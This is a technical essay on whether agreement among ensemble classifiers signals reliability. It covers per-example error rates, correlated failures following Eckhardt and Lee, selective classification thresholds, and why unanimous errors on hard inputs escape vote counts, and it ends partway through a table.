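# Agreement among an ensemble of classifiers as a signal of reliability, and why rare hard examples defeat it

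## What does the number of agreeing classifiers measure?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might label a photograph "cat" or "truck", or a head scan "bleeding" or "no bleeding". Engineers train it on examples with correct labels, using a learning algorithm that adjusts the program until its answers match most of the labels. They hope it will also do well on new inputs. An ensemble is a set of classifiers, called members, trained for the same task. Each member gives its own answer to every input, and N is the number of members.

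People usually build ensembles to improve accuracy. *Neural Network Ensembles* (Hansen and Salamon, 1990) was an early proposal to let neural networks vote. After tuning a single network, Hansen and Salamon reduced the remaining error by pooling several similar ones. Dietterich explains in *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* that voting helps when the members do better than guessing and make different errors, because the others can then outvote a member that is wrong.

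Ten votes out of ten for "cat" seem to deserve more trust than six out of ten, so the number of agreeing classifiers might indicate which answers to accept and which to pass to a person. Average accuracy is not enough to decide this. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) ran a brain-bleed detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration on 2,919 head scans. It was wrong on 592 of them, about one in five. A radiologist who knows that error rate still cannot tell whether a particular scan is one of the 592, and so has to check every answer with the same care. Fang and colleagues therefore trained five more networks to answer the same question about each scan, and counted how many agreed with the detector.

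### Why members trained on one task differ

If all members were identical, their agreement would carry no information. Dietterich lists several ways to make them differ, and the most direct is to give them different data. In bagging, each member learns from a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set, so some examples appear several times and roughly a third are left out. Designers can also vary each member's input features or its architecture (the arrangement and size of its layers). The members of an ensemble built to find volcanoes on Venus differed in both.

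Neural networks differ even without such measures. Their training starts from random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and uses the examples in shuffled order, often with random crops and flips of each image. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested sources of randomness one at a time on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each source, they trained 100 networks and held the other sources fixed. When only the starting weights varied, two networks disagreed on an average of 10.7 percent of the test images. They disagreed on 10.6 percent when only the order of the data varied, and on 10.5 percent when the only differences were tiny variations in the arithmetic of a graphics library. Varying all the sources together gave 10.7 percent.

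The effects of the separate sources of randomness therefore do not simply add together. Summers and Dinneen traced the reason to training itself, which amplifies any initial difference. They changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows and got nearly as much variation as from all the other sources combined. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found much the same after multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14 percent of test images, against 5.19 percent for networks with entirely different random choices. The gap was wider after short training. Fixing every random choice does not always make runs identical. In the experiments of *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), repeated runs on an ordinary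 processor gave identical predictions once the training algorithm contained no randomness, but on a graphics processor the weights diverged within 100 training steps even with everything else fixed.

But many current classifiers start from a network already trained on another task rather than from random weights, which leaves less room for chance. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) confirmed that changing one weight early in training makes otherwise identical networks diverge, but found pre-trained networks orders of magnitude more stable. For example, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares two language models that grade other models' answers, built from the same base model with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices). Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Chance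 still has some effect after pre-training. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) started every network from the same pre-trained weights and randomized only the last layer, but still found considerable disagreement, as the figures below show.

Ensemble members can also differ in architecture and model family. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that, among 17 models that answer questions about images, the average error correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. Training the same architecture with different seeds is still common because it takes no design work, though it does take computing time. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) describes an ensemble of networks that outline brain tumors and differ only in seed. It has only three networks because each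 takes about 29 hours to train.

### Two counts and the rate behind them

For a given input, the agreement count is the number of members that give the most common answer, and the error count is the number that give a wrong answer. An example with three invented images and ten members shows how much the two counts can differ.

| Image | Votes of the ten members | Agreement count | True class | Error count |
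|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat 10 | 10 | cat | 0 |
| B | frog 4, bird 2, cat 2, deer 2 | 4 | frog | 6 |
| C | horse 10 | 10 | deer | 10 |

Anyone who runs the ensemble can fill in the agreement count, since it needs only the members' answers. The error count also needs the true class, which nobody has yet when the ensemble is in use. In radiology, Fang and colleagues point out, specialists must do laborious labeling afterward to get it. Without the last two columns, images A and C look the same.

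With more than two classes, the error count does not determine the agreement count. Six members are wrong about image B, but their votes are split among three classes, so "frog" wins with only four votes. If all six had chosen "bird", the error count would still be 6, but the agreement count would rise from 4 to 6 and the wrong class would win. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes these cases by comparing every pair of members on every input and counting pairs that give the same wrong answer separately from pairs that give different wrong answers. In its worked example, five models and three inputs make 30 comparisons, of which 12 have the same wrong answer and 7 have different wrong answers.

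With only two classes, all wrong votes go to the same class. If E of the N members are wrong, the agreement count is the larger of E and N − E. With ten members, the count is 9 whether one member is wrong or nine are.

Both counts depend on which members happen to be in the ensemble, but they reflect an underlying quantity that does not, the per-example error rate θ(x). This is the probability that a member drawn at random from the training procedure is wrong on input x. Jordan estimated it directly by training 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. On average, the networks classified 94.42 percent of the test images correctly, so the average θ(x) was a little under 0.06. Some images were far from that average. Only 21,736 of the 60,000 networks classified test image 776 correctly, so its θ(x) was about 0.64. For image 796, θ(x) was about 0.39.

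Nobody trains 60,000 networks for practical use. An ensemble of ten estimates θ(x) as the fraction of its members that misclassify x. Computing this estimate requires the correct label, and for an image like number 776 its standard deviation is about 0.15.

### First an input, then the errors on it

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) introduced θ(x) in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* to study a proposal for safer software, in which several programmers independently write the same program and a majority vote among the versions decides the output. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of a population of programmers whose version would fail on input x. For classifiers, a training run takes the place of a programmer.

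Their model has two stages. First, an input arrives at random, according to how often inputs of each kind occur in use. Then the members, themselves a random sample from everything the training procedure could have produced, each either err on that input or do not, with probability θ(x) of erring. Once the input is fixed, the members behave like N tosses of one biased coin, and the probability that exactly k of them are wrong is

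P(k wrong | x) = C(N, k) · θ(x)^k · (1 − θ(x))^(N − k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of N. The bias of the coin changes from input to input. Averaging θ(x) over the inputs gives the ordinary error rate of a single member, the one figure that a standard accuracy test reports.

Eckhardt and Lee conceded that few software studies would ever choose their programmers at random. The assumption of random sampling is much easier to meet with neural networks, because training with a new seed draws another network from the same procedure. It fits less well when someone picks the members by hand, as Fang and colleagues did with five different architectures. We can still use θ(x) in that case, but the population it describes is partly hypothetical.

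θ(x) depends on the training procedure as well as the input, so changing the architecture, training data or training length may change it. Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small network with a larger one of the same design and checked which test images kept a unanimous answer across 50 training runs. In a set of breast ultrasound images, 30.8 percent were unanimous with one network and split with the other.

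### Three kinds of input

When θ(x) is near 0, almost every member is right and the agreement count is high. When θ(x) is near one half, the members split, and the winning answer may well depend on which classifiers the ensemble happens to contain. When θ(x) is near 1, almost every member is wrong, and the agreement count is high again if they give the same wrong answer.

With two classes, the probability that all N members agree is θ(x)^N + (1 − θ(x))^N, which stays the same if θ(x) and 1 − θ(x) are swapped. Ten members agree unanimously about 82 percent of the time on an input with θ(x) = 0.02, and equally often on one with θ(x) = 0.98. At θ(x) = 0.5 they do so about once in 500 inputs. A split vote is therefore good evidence that θ(x) is somewhere in the middle, while a unanimous vote could mean that it is near 0 or near 1. Having more classes helps a little, because when nearly all members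 are wrong they may choose different wrong answers, which would split the vote. But no count of votes can reveal a unanimous error, where all members give the same wrong answer, as they do on image C.

Lockfisch and colleagues trained 50 networks for each combination of data set and architecture, 1,500 in all, and used them to sort real medical images. They called an image correct-stable if all the networks were right, incorrect-stable if all gave the same wrong answer, and unstable if their answers differed. The networks in each group had similar average accuracy. In the main experiments, only two differed from the best of their group by more than chance could explain. Yet the share of unstable images ranged from 1.2 percent in one combination, on blood cells, to 50 percent in another, on breast ultrasound, where the diagnosis for half the images could depend on a random seed. Comparing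 several networks reveals unstable images, but it did not reveal the incorrect-stable ones, which were especially noticeable among the chest X-rays.

The agreement count measures how little the answer depends on which member gives it. With two classes, the count divided by N estimates the larger of θ(x) and 1 − θ(x). This estimate is somewhat too high when the two are close, because the count is always taken from the majority. Agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that, among the inputs the ensemble receives, those with θ(x) near 0 outnumber those with θ(x) near 1.

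Predictions on which all the classifiers agree are usually right more often than those with some dissent, by a margin that varies with the task. In Fang and colleagues' study of brain scans, all five networks agreed with the detector on 1,617 of the 2,919 scans, and the detector was right on 1,479 of those. At least one network dissented on the other 1,302, where the detector was wrong 454 times. Someone who checked only the scans with dissent could therefore have caught about three quarters of the detector's errors. The other 138 errors occurred on scans with full agreement, most of which showed either extremely faint bleeding or a feature that closely resembled bleeding.

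## How does an agreement count become a decision to trust an input?

A radiologist who checks every scan on which any classifier dissents, and accepts the rest, is applying a threshold to the agreement count. To choose a threshold, engineers need inputs with known labels that no member saw during training. They run every member on each input, record the agreement count and whether the most common answer is right, and then measure the accuracy at each count. If accuracy rises with the count, as it usually does, they pick the lowest count at which the answers are accurate enough for the job. In use, the system answers the inputs that reach the threshold and refers the others, usually to a person.

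El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called this arrangement selective classification, and described it as a trade-off between risk and coverage. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers itself, and risk is the error rate among those answers. If a(x) is the agreement count on input x and t is the threshold, then

coverage(t) = P(a(x) ≥ t), and risk(t) = P(the answer is wrong | a(x) ≥ t).

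When it answers only on full agreement, Fang and colleagues' brain-bleed detector has 55 percent coverage and 8.5 percent risk, compared with 20.3 percent risk when it answers everything. More permissive rules are possible when there are more possible agreement counts. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) covers the full range for language models, from accepting any plurality to requiring unanimity.

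Each threshold gives one pair of values, and plotting all the pairs gives the risk-coverage curve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with that of a perfect ranking, which would accept every right answer before any wrong one. For a classifier with accuracy A, a perfect ranking has no risk until coverage reaches A. At any higher coverage c, the risk is 1 − A/c. The brain-bleed detector is right on 79.7 percent of scans, so a perfect ranking could have accepted 55 percent of them without error, while the agreement count had a risk of 8.5 percent at that coverage.

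Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Another common summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a useless one has 0.5. Splitting the brain scans into those with full agreement and those with dissent gives an AUROC of 0.70.

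Both summaries have known weaknesses. Rabanser and Papernot note that area measures can favor classifiers that were already accurate, and that a method with a better AUROC does not always have the better curve. AUROC can also be high when the top bin contains a worrying number of errors. For example, if 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong answers are unanimous, separating unanimous answers from the rest gives an AUROC of 0.90. But a tenth of all the errors are in the unanimous bin, and no stricter threshold on the count can remove them.

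### Five independent members

Suppose that two classes, cat and dog, are equally common, and that each of five members is wrong on 10 percent of inputs, independently of the others and equally often for both classes. Four members vote "cat" and one votes "dog". If the animal is a cat, the probability of this split is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1. If it is a dog, the probability is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9. The ratio of these probabilities is (0.9/0.1)³ = 729, so the odds are 729 to 1 that the animal is a cat. In general, if p is the probability that a member is right, q is 1 − p, and the majority leads by d votes, the odds that the majority is right are (p/q)^d to 1.

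| Vote | Share of inputs | Odds that the majority is right | Coverage with the threshold here | Risk with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 59.05% | 59,049 to 1 | 59.05% | 0.002% |
| 4–1 | 32.85% | 729 to 1 | 91.90% | 0.05% |
| 3–2 | 8.10% | 9 to 1 | 100% | 0.86% |

Referring only the 3–2 votes would send one input in twelve to a person and cut the risk from 0.86 to 0.05 percent. Requiring unanimity would send another third of the inputs to a person but remove very few more errors.

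Only the lead matters in this formula, so votes of 3–0, 4–1 and 50–47 all have the same odds of being right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) works through a case with 14 independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. The majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent when the vote is 8–6.

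Some dissent is normal in a large ensemble even when it works well. With 20 independent members that are each right 90 percent of the time, Sasahara and colleagues calculate that the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two members vote on each side in about 61 percent of cases. If the ensemble answered only when its members were unanimous, it would answer just 12 percent of inputs. The share of inputs answered also falls with more votes in practice. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) uses votes from a language model to predict the results of product tests. Requiring unanimity there left 55.5 percent of inputs answered with three votes and 42.0 percent with five.

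The odds also depend on how common the classes are. If only one animal in 100 is a cat, the odds that a 4–1 vote for "cat" is correct are 729 × 1/99, or about 7 to 1. This matters for medical screening, where most people do not have the disease.

### Why the bins have to be measured

Real ensembles fall far short of these odds. When a brain-bleed detector and the five networks checking it all agreed, the odds that they were right were about 11 to 1. If each had been wrong on one scan in five, independently of the others, the odds would have been 4,096 to 1.

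The main reason is that some inputs are hard for every member, so the members' errors are not independent. Suppose the per-example error rate θ(x) is 0.02 for nine inputs in ten and 0.82 for the tenth. Each member is still wrong on 10 percent of inputs on average, but the odds that a 5–0 vote is correct drop from 59,049 to 1 to about 22 to 1. Each member's accuracy is the same here as in the ideal case, so engineers have to count the errors in each bin to tell the two apart.

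Schetinin, Partridge and colleagues, in *Experimental Comparison of Classification Uncertainty for Randomised and Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles*, did this for two ways of building ensembles of decision trees, which are classifiers that ask a series of questions about the input. They called an answer confident if at least a set share of the trees gave it, and suggested 99 percent as an example. On artificial data with two overlapping classes, the two ensembles had almost the same accuracy, 87.1 and 87.2 percent. Their confident answers were very different:

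| Ensemble | Confident and right | Uncertain | Confident and wrong | Risk among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trees | 78.9% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| Bayesian trees | 63.3% | 34.4% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

At 99 percent agreement, the randomized trees were wrong more than 12 percent of the time, so the level of agreement can't be read directly as the chance of being right. Their results also varied a lot between repetitions on different parts of the data. A strict threshold can also reject too many correct answers. On a set of sonar signals, the Bayesian trees were right 81 percent of the time, but none of their answers counted as confident, so the system would have referred every input.

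Measuring the bins takes a lot of labeled data if the target risk is low. When engineers find no errors among n unanimous inputs, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the risk is below about 3/n, which is 1 percent for 300 inputs. Confirming odds of 59,049 to 1 would take about 177,000 unanimous inputs without an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, account for this sampling error when setting the threshold. The user names an acceptable risk, and their method rejects enough inputs to stay within it with high probability. But the labeled inputs still have to resemble those the system will receive in use.

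Referring close votes also has theoretical support that does not assume independence. Freund, Mansour and Schapire (2004), in *Generalization Bounds for Averaged Classifiers*, study a weighted vote between two classes in which every candidate classifier takes part. A classifier's weight shrinks exponentially as its error rate on the training data rises, and the system gives no answer when the two sides have similar total weights. Freund and colleagues proved that its answers would rarely change with a different training sample, and they proved limits on its errors and on how often it abstains.

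In their example, the best available classifier is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, but the limited training data leads engineers to pick one that is wrong on 5 percent. Ideally, the weighted vote would abstain on about 4 percent of inputs and be wrong on about 1 percent. So abstaining can remove errors that come from having too little data to find the best classifier, but not the errors that the best classifier would make, since the other good classifiers may well make them too.

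### Votes, probabilities and entropy

A vote leaves out part of what each member computes. A neural network usually outputs one number for each class, and the numbers add up to 1, so people treat them as probabilities. The network votes for the class with the largest number, and that number is the simplest measure of its confidence. Engineers can average the members' probabilities instead of counting votes.

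They can then calculate the entropy of the average, −Σ p ln p, where p is the average probability of a class and the sum runs over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With two classes it is highest, at about 0.69, when they are equally likely. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, use the fact that this entropy splits exactly into two parts:

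entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement between the members.

Three invented images show how this differs from a count.

| Probability of "cat" from each of five members | Vote | Average | Entropy of the average | Part due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 from all five | 5–0 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.55 from all five | 5–0 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 from three, 0.01 from two | 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

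The agreement count puts the first two images in the same bin, although all five members are nearly undecided about the second. Entropy places the second image close to the third. Entropy can also rank inputs within a bin. With ten members and two classes, the agreement count has only six possible values, from 5 to 10, and the threshold cannot be stricter than unanimity. If the unanimous bin is still too risky, engineers can use the average probabilities to refer its least certain inputs. This will not help with an image that all the members misclassify with 0.99 confidence.

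Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, compared votes with averaged probabilities for 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The averaged probabilities were better calibrated, meaning they matched the actual frequency of right answers more closely. Averaging produced more errors overall, but fewer on the inputs with the lowest predicted error, which are the ones a selective system would accept.

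Disagreement can be a poor guide when used in place of the members' own uncertainty. Bernardino and Aparicio simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members that sort cases into two classes. Each case had some ambiguity that affected all members alike, plus separate noise for each member that was larger in some cases than in others. They kept the ensemble's answers fixed and changed only the order in which a reviewer would see the cases. For a reviewer who could check 10 percent of the cases, the share of errors caught would be 13 to 65 percentage points lower when following disagreement alone than when following entropy. Disagreement did worse in all 40 main settings.

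Shared ambiguity helps to explain this result. It moves all the members toward the class boundary together, so they become uncertain without disagreeing much. Noise that affects each member separately can produce plenty of disagreement even when their average is well on the correct side of the boundary.

Disagreement compared worse as the ensemble grew. In the settings where the noise varied most between cases, its shortfall rose from 13 points with 3 members to 57 with 50. Averaging over M members divides the variance of their separate noise by M, so most remaining errors in a large ensemble come from the shared ambiguity. For a closely related classifier, Bernardino and Aparicio proved that the spread of the members' outputs can change the estimated probability of error by at most an amount proportional to 1/M.

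They tested no trained classifiers, and they measured disagreement from probabilities rather than votes. A vote count might lose less, because an average close to the boundary tends to split the vote even when the members' probabilities are very similar. But *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports a similar pattern with trained networks on a related task, detecting images unlike the training data. Most of the entropy came from the members' own uncertainty, and disagreement did not reliably add anything.

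### Using the pattern of disagreement

Once engineers have measured the accuracy in each bin, they can replace a count of nine out of ten with, say, a 97 percent chance of being right. This makes the score easier to read, but the system will still accept inputs in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot argue that calibration methods in general do little for the risk-coverage curve, because stretching or compressing a score rarely changes the ranking. To improve selection, engineers need a score that ranks the inputs differently.

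One option is to train a small additional network to decide which answers to reject, as Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues did in *DEGRE*. It uses the largest average probability and the entropy of the average to predict when the ensemble will be wrong, and it learns to do this from a separate set of labeled images. On twelve sets of medical images, with ensembles of three or five members, this cut the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 68.2 percent compared with a standard ensemble. The rejection threshold depends on the user's goals, which in these tests were 99 percent accuracy and a 5 percent rejection rate.

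These results are weaker evidence for disagreement as a signal of reliability than they may seem. Nguyen Hong and colleagues call the entropy of the average prediction "disagreement", but it also includes each member's uncertainty. With two classes, both inputs to the small network depend on a single average probability, so the network gets no separate information about how much the members differ. Some tests were probably also very small. On one set of head scans, every reported rejection rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests a test set of about 30 images.

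Other methods do not need a full ensemble. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a score that needs only one training run. The score compares the network's final answer with the answers of copies saved earlier in training, then adds up the disagreements with different weights. A simpler version used only the time of the last disagreement, but that time varied too much from run to run.

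In *Great Models Think Alike*, Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023) compare a classifier with a large general-purpose model that has not learned the task. For each new image, they find the training images most similar to it in each model's internal representation and measure how well the two lists match. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the classifier was more accurate where the match was closer. Adjusting the classifier's confidence using the match detected errors better, as measured by AUROC, than the unadjusted confidence did.

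### When average disagreement equals average error

All these thresholds depend on labeled data at some point. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that a classifier's average error can sometimes be estimated without labels. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random choices, and counted how often the two networks disagreed on new images. If each network is wrong on a fraction ε of the images, the two could disagree on any fraction from 0 to 2ε. The disagreement rate was usually close to ε. For networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights, the average error was 33.7 percent and the average disagreement was 30.7 percent. The match was looser on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, with 68.1 percent error and 59.5 percent disagreement.

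Disagreement roughly equals error over the whole test set, but not on each image. Many images have more disagreement than error, many others have more error than disagreement, and the differences roughly cancel out. This contradicts the simple explanation that every image is either so easy that all networks get it right or so hard that they all guess at random, because disagreement would then equal error on each image.

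Jiang and colleagues proved that the differences cancel out exactly, on average over training runs, if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated for each class. Calibration for the class "cat", for example, means that among images that a fraction q of the runs label "cat", a fraction q really are cats. A weaker condition, calibration averaged over the classes, is also enough.

If 80 percent of runs call an image of a cat or dog a cat, two random runs disagree about it with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80 of 100 such images are cats, and 20 percent of runs get each of them wrong. The other 20 are dogs, and 80 percent of runs get each of them wrong. The average error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32 percent.

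The same example shows why the method cannot identify individual errors. The votes look identical on all 100 images, but the error rate θ(x) is 0.2 for the cats and 0.8 for the dogs. For any two-class task, the probability that two random runs disagree on x is 2θ(x)(1 − θ(x)), so the average disagreement equals the average error only if the mean of θ(x) is twice the mean of θ(x)². Images with θ(x) below one half contribute more disagreement than error, which must offset the images above one half, which contribute less. An image that every run gets wrong contributes no disagreement. Calibration would rule out such images, because at q = 1 every image has to belong to the class that all the runs chose.

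Kirsch and Gal object that the argument is circular, because checking an ensemble's calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. They also show that the proof does not depend on having two networks. The disagreement rate that Jiang and colleagues use is the expected error calculated from a probabilistic classifier's own probabilities, so it is correct if those probabilities are correct. After reading a draft of the criticism, Jiang and colleagues added a caveat to their final version acknowledging that checking calibration requires labels. They suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when new data resemble the training data.

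Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with their 25 networks. Calibration got worse as disagreement increased, both on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source and had worse calibration overall. Still, the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, a pattern that the calibration argument does not fully explain.

On unfamiliar data, classifiers can agree on most inputs and still be wrong on most of them. Jiang and colleagues further trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on one style of picture and tested them on other styles with the same seven classes. Networks trained on cartoons and tested on artworks disagreed on 25.3 percent of images and were wrong on 25.6 percent. Networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons disagreed on only 21 percent but were wrong on 67 percent.

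## Why are the members' errors not independent?

The members of an ensemble usually train separately, with unrelated random seeds and no access to one another's answers, so one might expect their errors to be unrelated too. Engineers once hoped the same of programs written by separate teams. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts Avizienis's reliability argument for this method: if each program rarely fails and the failures are independent, the chance that a majority fails shrinks exponentially as the number of programs grows.

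Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs developed separately do not necessarily fail independently. Unless every input is equally hard, the programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the choice of one program has no influence on the choice of the next. Knight and Leveson observed such joint failures in an experiment with human programmers, which researchers repeated with AI programmers in 2026.

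Eckhardt and Lee's example uses two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the two results were independent, both would be tails with probability 0.25. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. Neither coin affects the other, but tails on one makes it more likely that the condition favors tails, which raises the chance of tails on the other from 0.5 to 0.52.

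### The variance of difficulty

For classifiers, the input takes the place of the condition. On a given input x, two members err independently, each with probability θ(x), so the chance that both are wrong is θ(x)². Let E stand for the average over inputs, and let p = E[θ] be the ordinary error rate of a single member. On a random input,

P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

Var(θ), the variance of θ, is the average squared distance between θ(x) and p. The second equality is the definition of variance rearranged. If errors were independent, the probability of a joint error would be p². Since variance is never negative, the actual probability is at least p², and it equals p² only if θ(x) is the same for almost all inputs.

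*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) gives the same result in a more intuitive form. If one member is wrong on a random input, the chance that another is also wrong is p + Var(θ)/p. In the earlier example, θ(x) is 0.02 for nine inputs in ten and 0.82 for the tenth, so p is 0.1 and the variance is 0.0576. Once one member has erred, another errs with probability 0.68 instead of 0.10. The gap widens with more members. Ten members would all be wrong together on about 1.4 percent of inputs, compared with one input in ten billion if their errors were independent.

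A low error rate does not make errors independent. Eckhardt and Lee describe programs that all work on most inputs, while a few of them fail on a small portion. Failures are then rare but concentrated on the same inputs. The result is also an average over all the pairs that the procedure could produce, so two particular members can fail on entirely different inputs without refuting the model.

Popov and Littlewood call the model essentially conceptual because its parameters are difficult to estimate for software. They are much easier to estimate for classifiers, which can easily answer thousands of labeled inputs. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that two answers to each labeled question are enough. The share of wrong answers estimates p, and the share of questions with two wrong answers estimates E[θ²]. These two numbers also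 give the correlation between the errors, Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)), which is 0.64 in the example above.

Liu applied this to small language models that answered yes-or-no questions, treating repeated answers from one model as the members. One task was to decide whether two questions were duplicates. Liu raised the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2.0, which made its answers more random. Single answers became less accurate, but their errors also became less correlated. A majority vote of five answers was 0.06 percentage points less accurate than a single answer at the low temperature, but 2.57 points more accurate at the high temperature.

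### What a majority can and cannot correct

With two classes and an odd number N of members, the majority is wrong if at least (N + 1)/2 members are wrong. On an input with error rate θ, this has probability

h(θ, N) = Σ C(N, k) · θ^k · (1 − θ)^(N − k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N.

The majority's error rate over all inputs is the average of h(θ(x), N) over the difficulty distribution. Reliability engineers traditionally put the single number p into h instead. Eckhardt and Lee point out that this amounts to assuming all inputs are equally hard.

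As N grows, the share of wrong votes on an input settles close to θ(x). The majority becomes almost surely right if θ(x) is below one half and almost surely wrong if it is above. At exactly one half, it remains a coin toss. The error rate of a very large ensemble is therefore

P(θ > ½) + ½ · P(θ = ½).

Voting removes the occasional errors on easy inputs, but it also removes the occasional right answers on hard ones. In the ensemble where θ(x) is 0.02 or 0.82, these two effects cancel out when the ensemble is large. A single member and a majority vote of a thousand members are both wrong on 10 percent of inputs, while a majority vote of three is wrong on about 9.3 percent.

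The same limit applies when difficulty varies smoothly. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a model in which each member has a hidden score for every input and errs when the score is too low. Part of the score is common to all members, and the rest is separate for each. If ρ is the fraction of the score's variance that is common and each member is right with probability α, the error rate of a very large ensemble is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This rate approaches zero only as ρ does. For members that are right 90 percent of the time, it is 3.5 percent when half the variance is common and 0.5 percent when a quarter is.

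The rate of joint errors also limits the share of hard examples. Wherever θ(x) is above one half, θ(x)² is above one quarter, so the share of hard examples is at most 4 × E[θ²]. In *How many classifiers do we need?*, Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) found that the factor is usually much smaller than 4 for neural networks. They trained networks of several designs and sizes on image collections. Among those that classified every training image correctly, the factor was below 4/3, with one exception. With a factor of 4/3, if two such networks are both wrong on 3 percent of new images, at most about 4 percent of the images are hard examples. Kim and colleagues proved a related bound, but the factor of 4/3 for trained networks in general is a conjecture.

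### Eckhardt and Lee's numerical cases

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of how θ(x) varies in real software, so they postulated several distributions and calculated the consequences. In the distribution they considered reasonable to expect, every program is right on 98.98 percent of inputs. On the rest, θ(x) ranges from 0.01 to 0.10, and higher values are increasingly rare. A single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000.

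Suppose the programs control an aircraft and their majority vote must fail on fewer than one input in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but the postulated distribution requires 17. This distribution contains no hard examples, since no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. When the target is this strict, modest differences in difficulty are enough to make the independence estimate far too low.

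They also compared distributions with different maximum values of θ(x). When θ(x) never exceeded 0.05 and a single program failed on 0.5 inputs per million, 9 programs were enough to meet the same target. When θ(x) went up to 0.15 and a single program failed on 5.5 inputs per million, it took 21. With independent failures, 3 programs would have been enough in both cases.

Once θ(x) is one half or more for some inputs, adding programs can stop helping or make the system less reliable. In one such case, the failure rate leveled off at 5 in a million as programs were added. In another, it was lowest with seven programs and rose with more, although even a very large number remained better than one. Eckhardt and Lee also found cases where a large system was less reliable than a single program. In the simplest, 60 percent of programs fail on a small set of inputs and none fail on the rest, so each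 added pair of programs makes the system less reliable. They thought this example perhaps highly unlikely, and called for data on real programs.

An average error rate below one half therefore doesn't guarantee that voting helps. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting does help if hard examples, in every range of θ(x) above one half, are no more common than examples in the mirror-image range below it. For instance, the condition requires inputs with θ(x) between 0.6 and 0.7 to be no more common than those between 0.3 and 0.4. Voting can still help when this condition fails.

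### The best number of members

An error rate that falls and then rises may seem odd, since each input moves in only one direction as members join. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, explains it by working out what two extra votes do. They can change the result only if the majority led by a single vote and both new votes go against it. Going from N to N + 2 members therefore changes the probability of error on an input by

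C(N, (N + 1)/2) · [θ(1 − θ)]^((N + 1)/2) · (2θ − 1).

The last factor sets the direction of the change, so errors become rarer if θ is below one half and more common if it is above. The middle factor determines how long the change continues, and it shrinks quickly when θ is close to 0 or 1 and slowly when θ is close to one half. Easy inputs with a low θ soon have almost no errors left to remove, while errors on inputs with θ just above one half keep becoming more common.

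One of Liu's examples has θ(x) = 0.1 for 70 percent of inputs and 0.6 for the other 30 percent.

| Members | Error where θ = 0.1 | Error where θ = 0.6 | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 64.8% | 21.4% |
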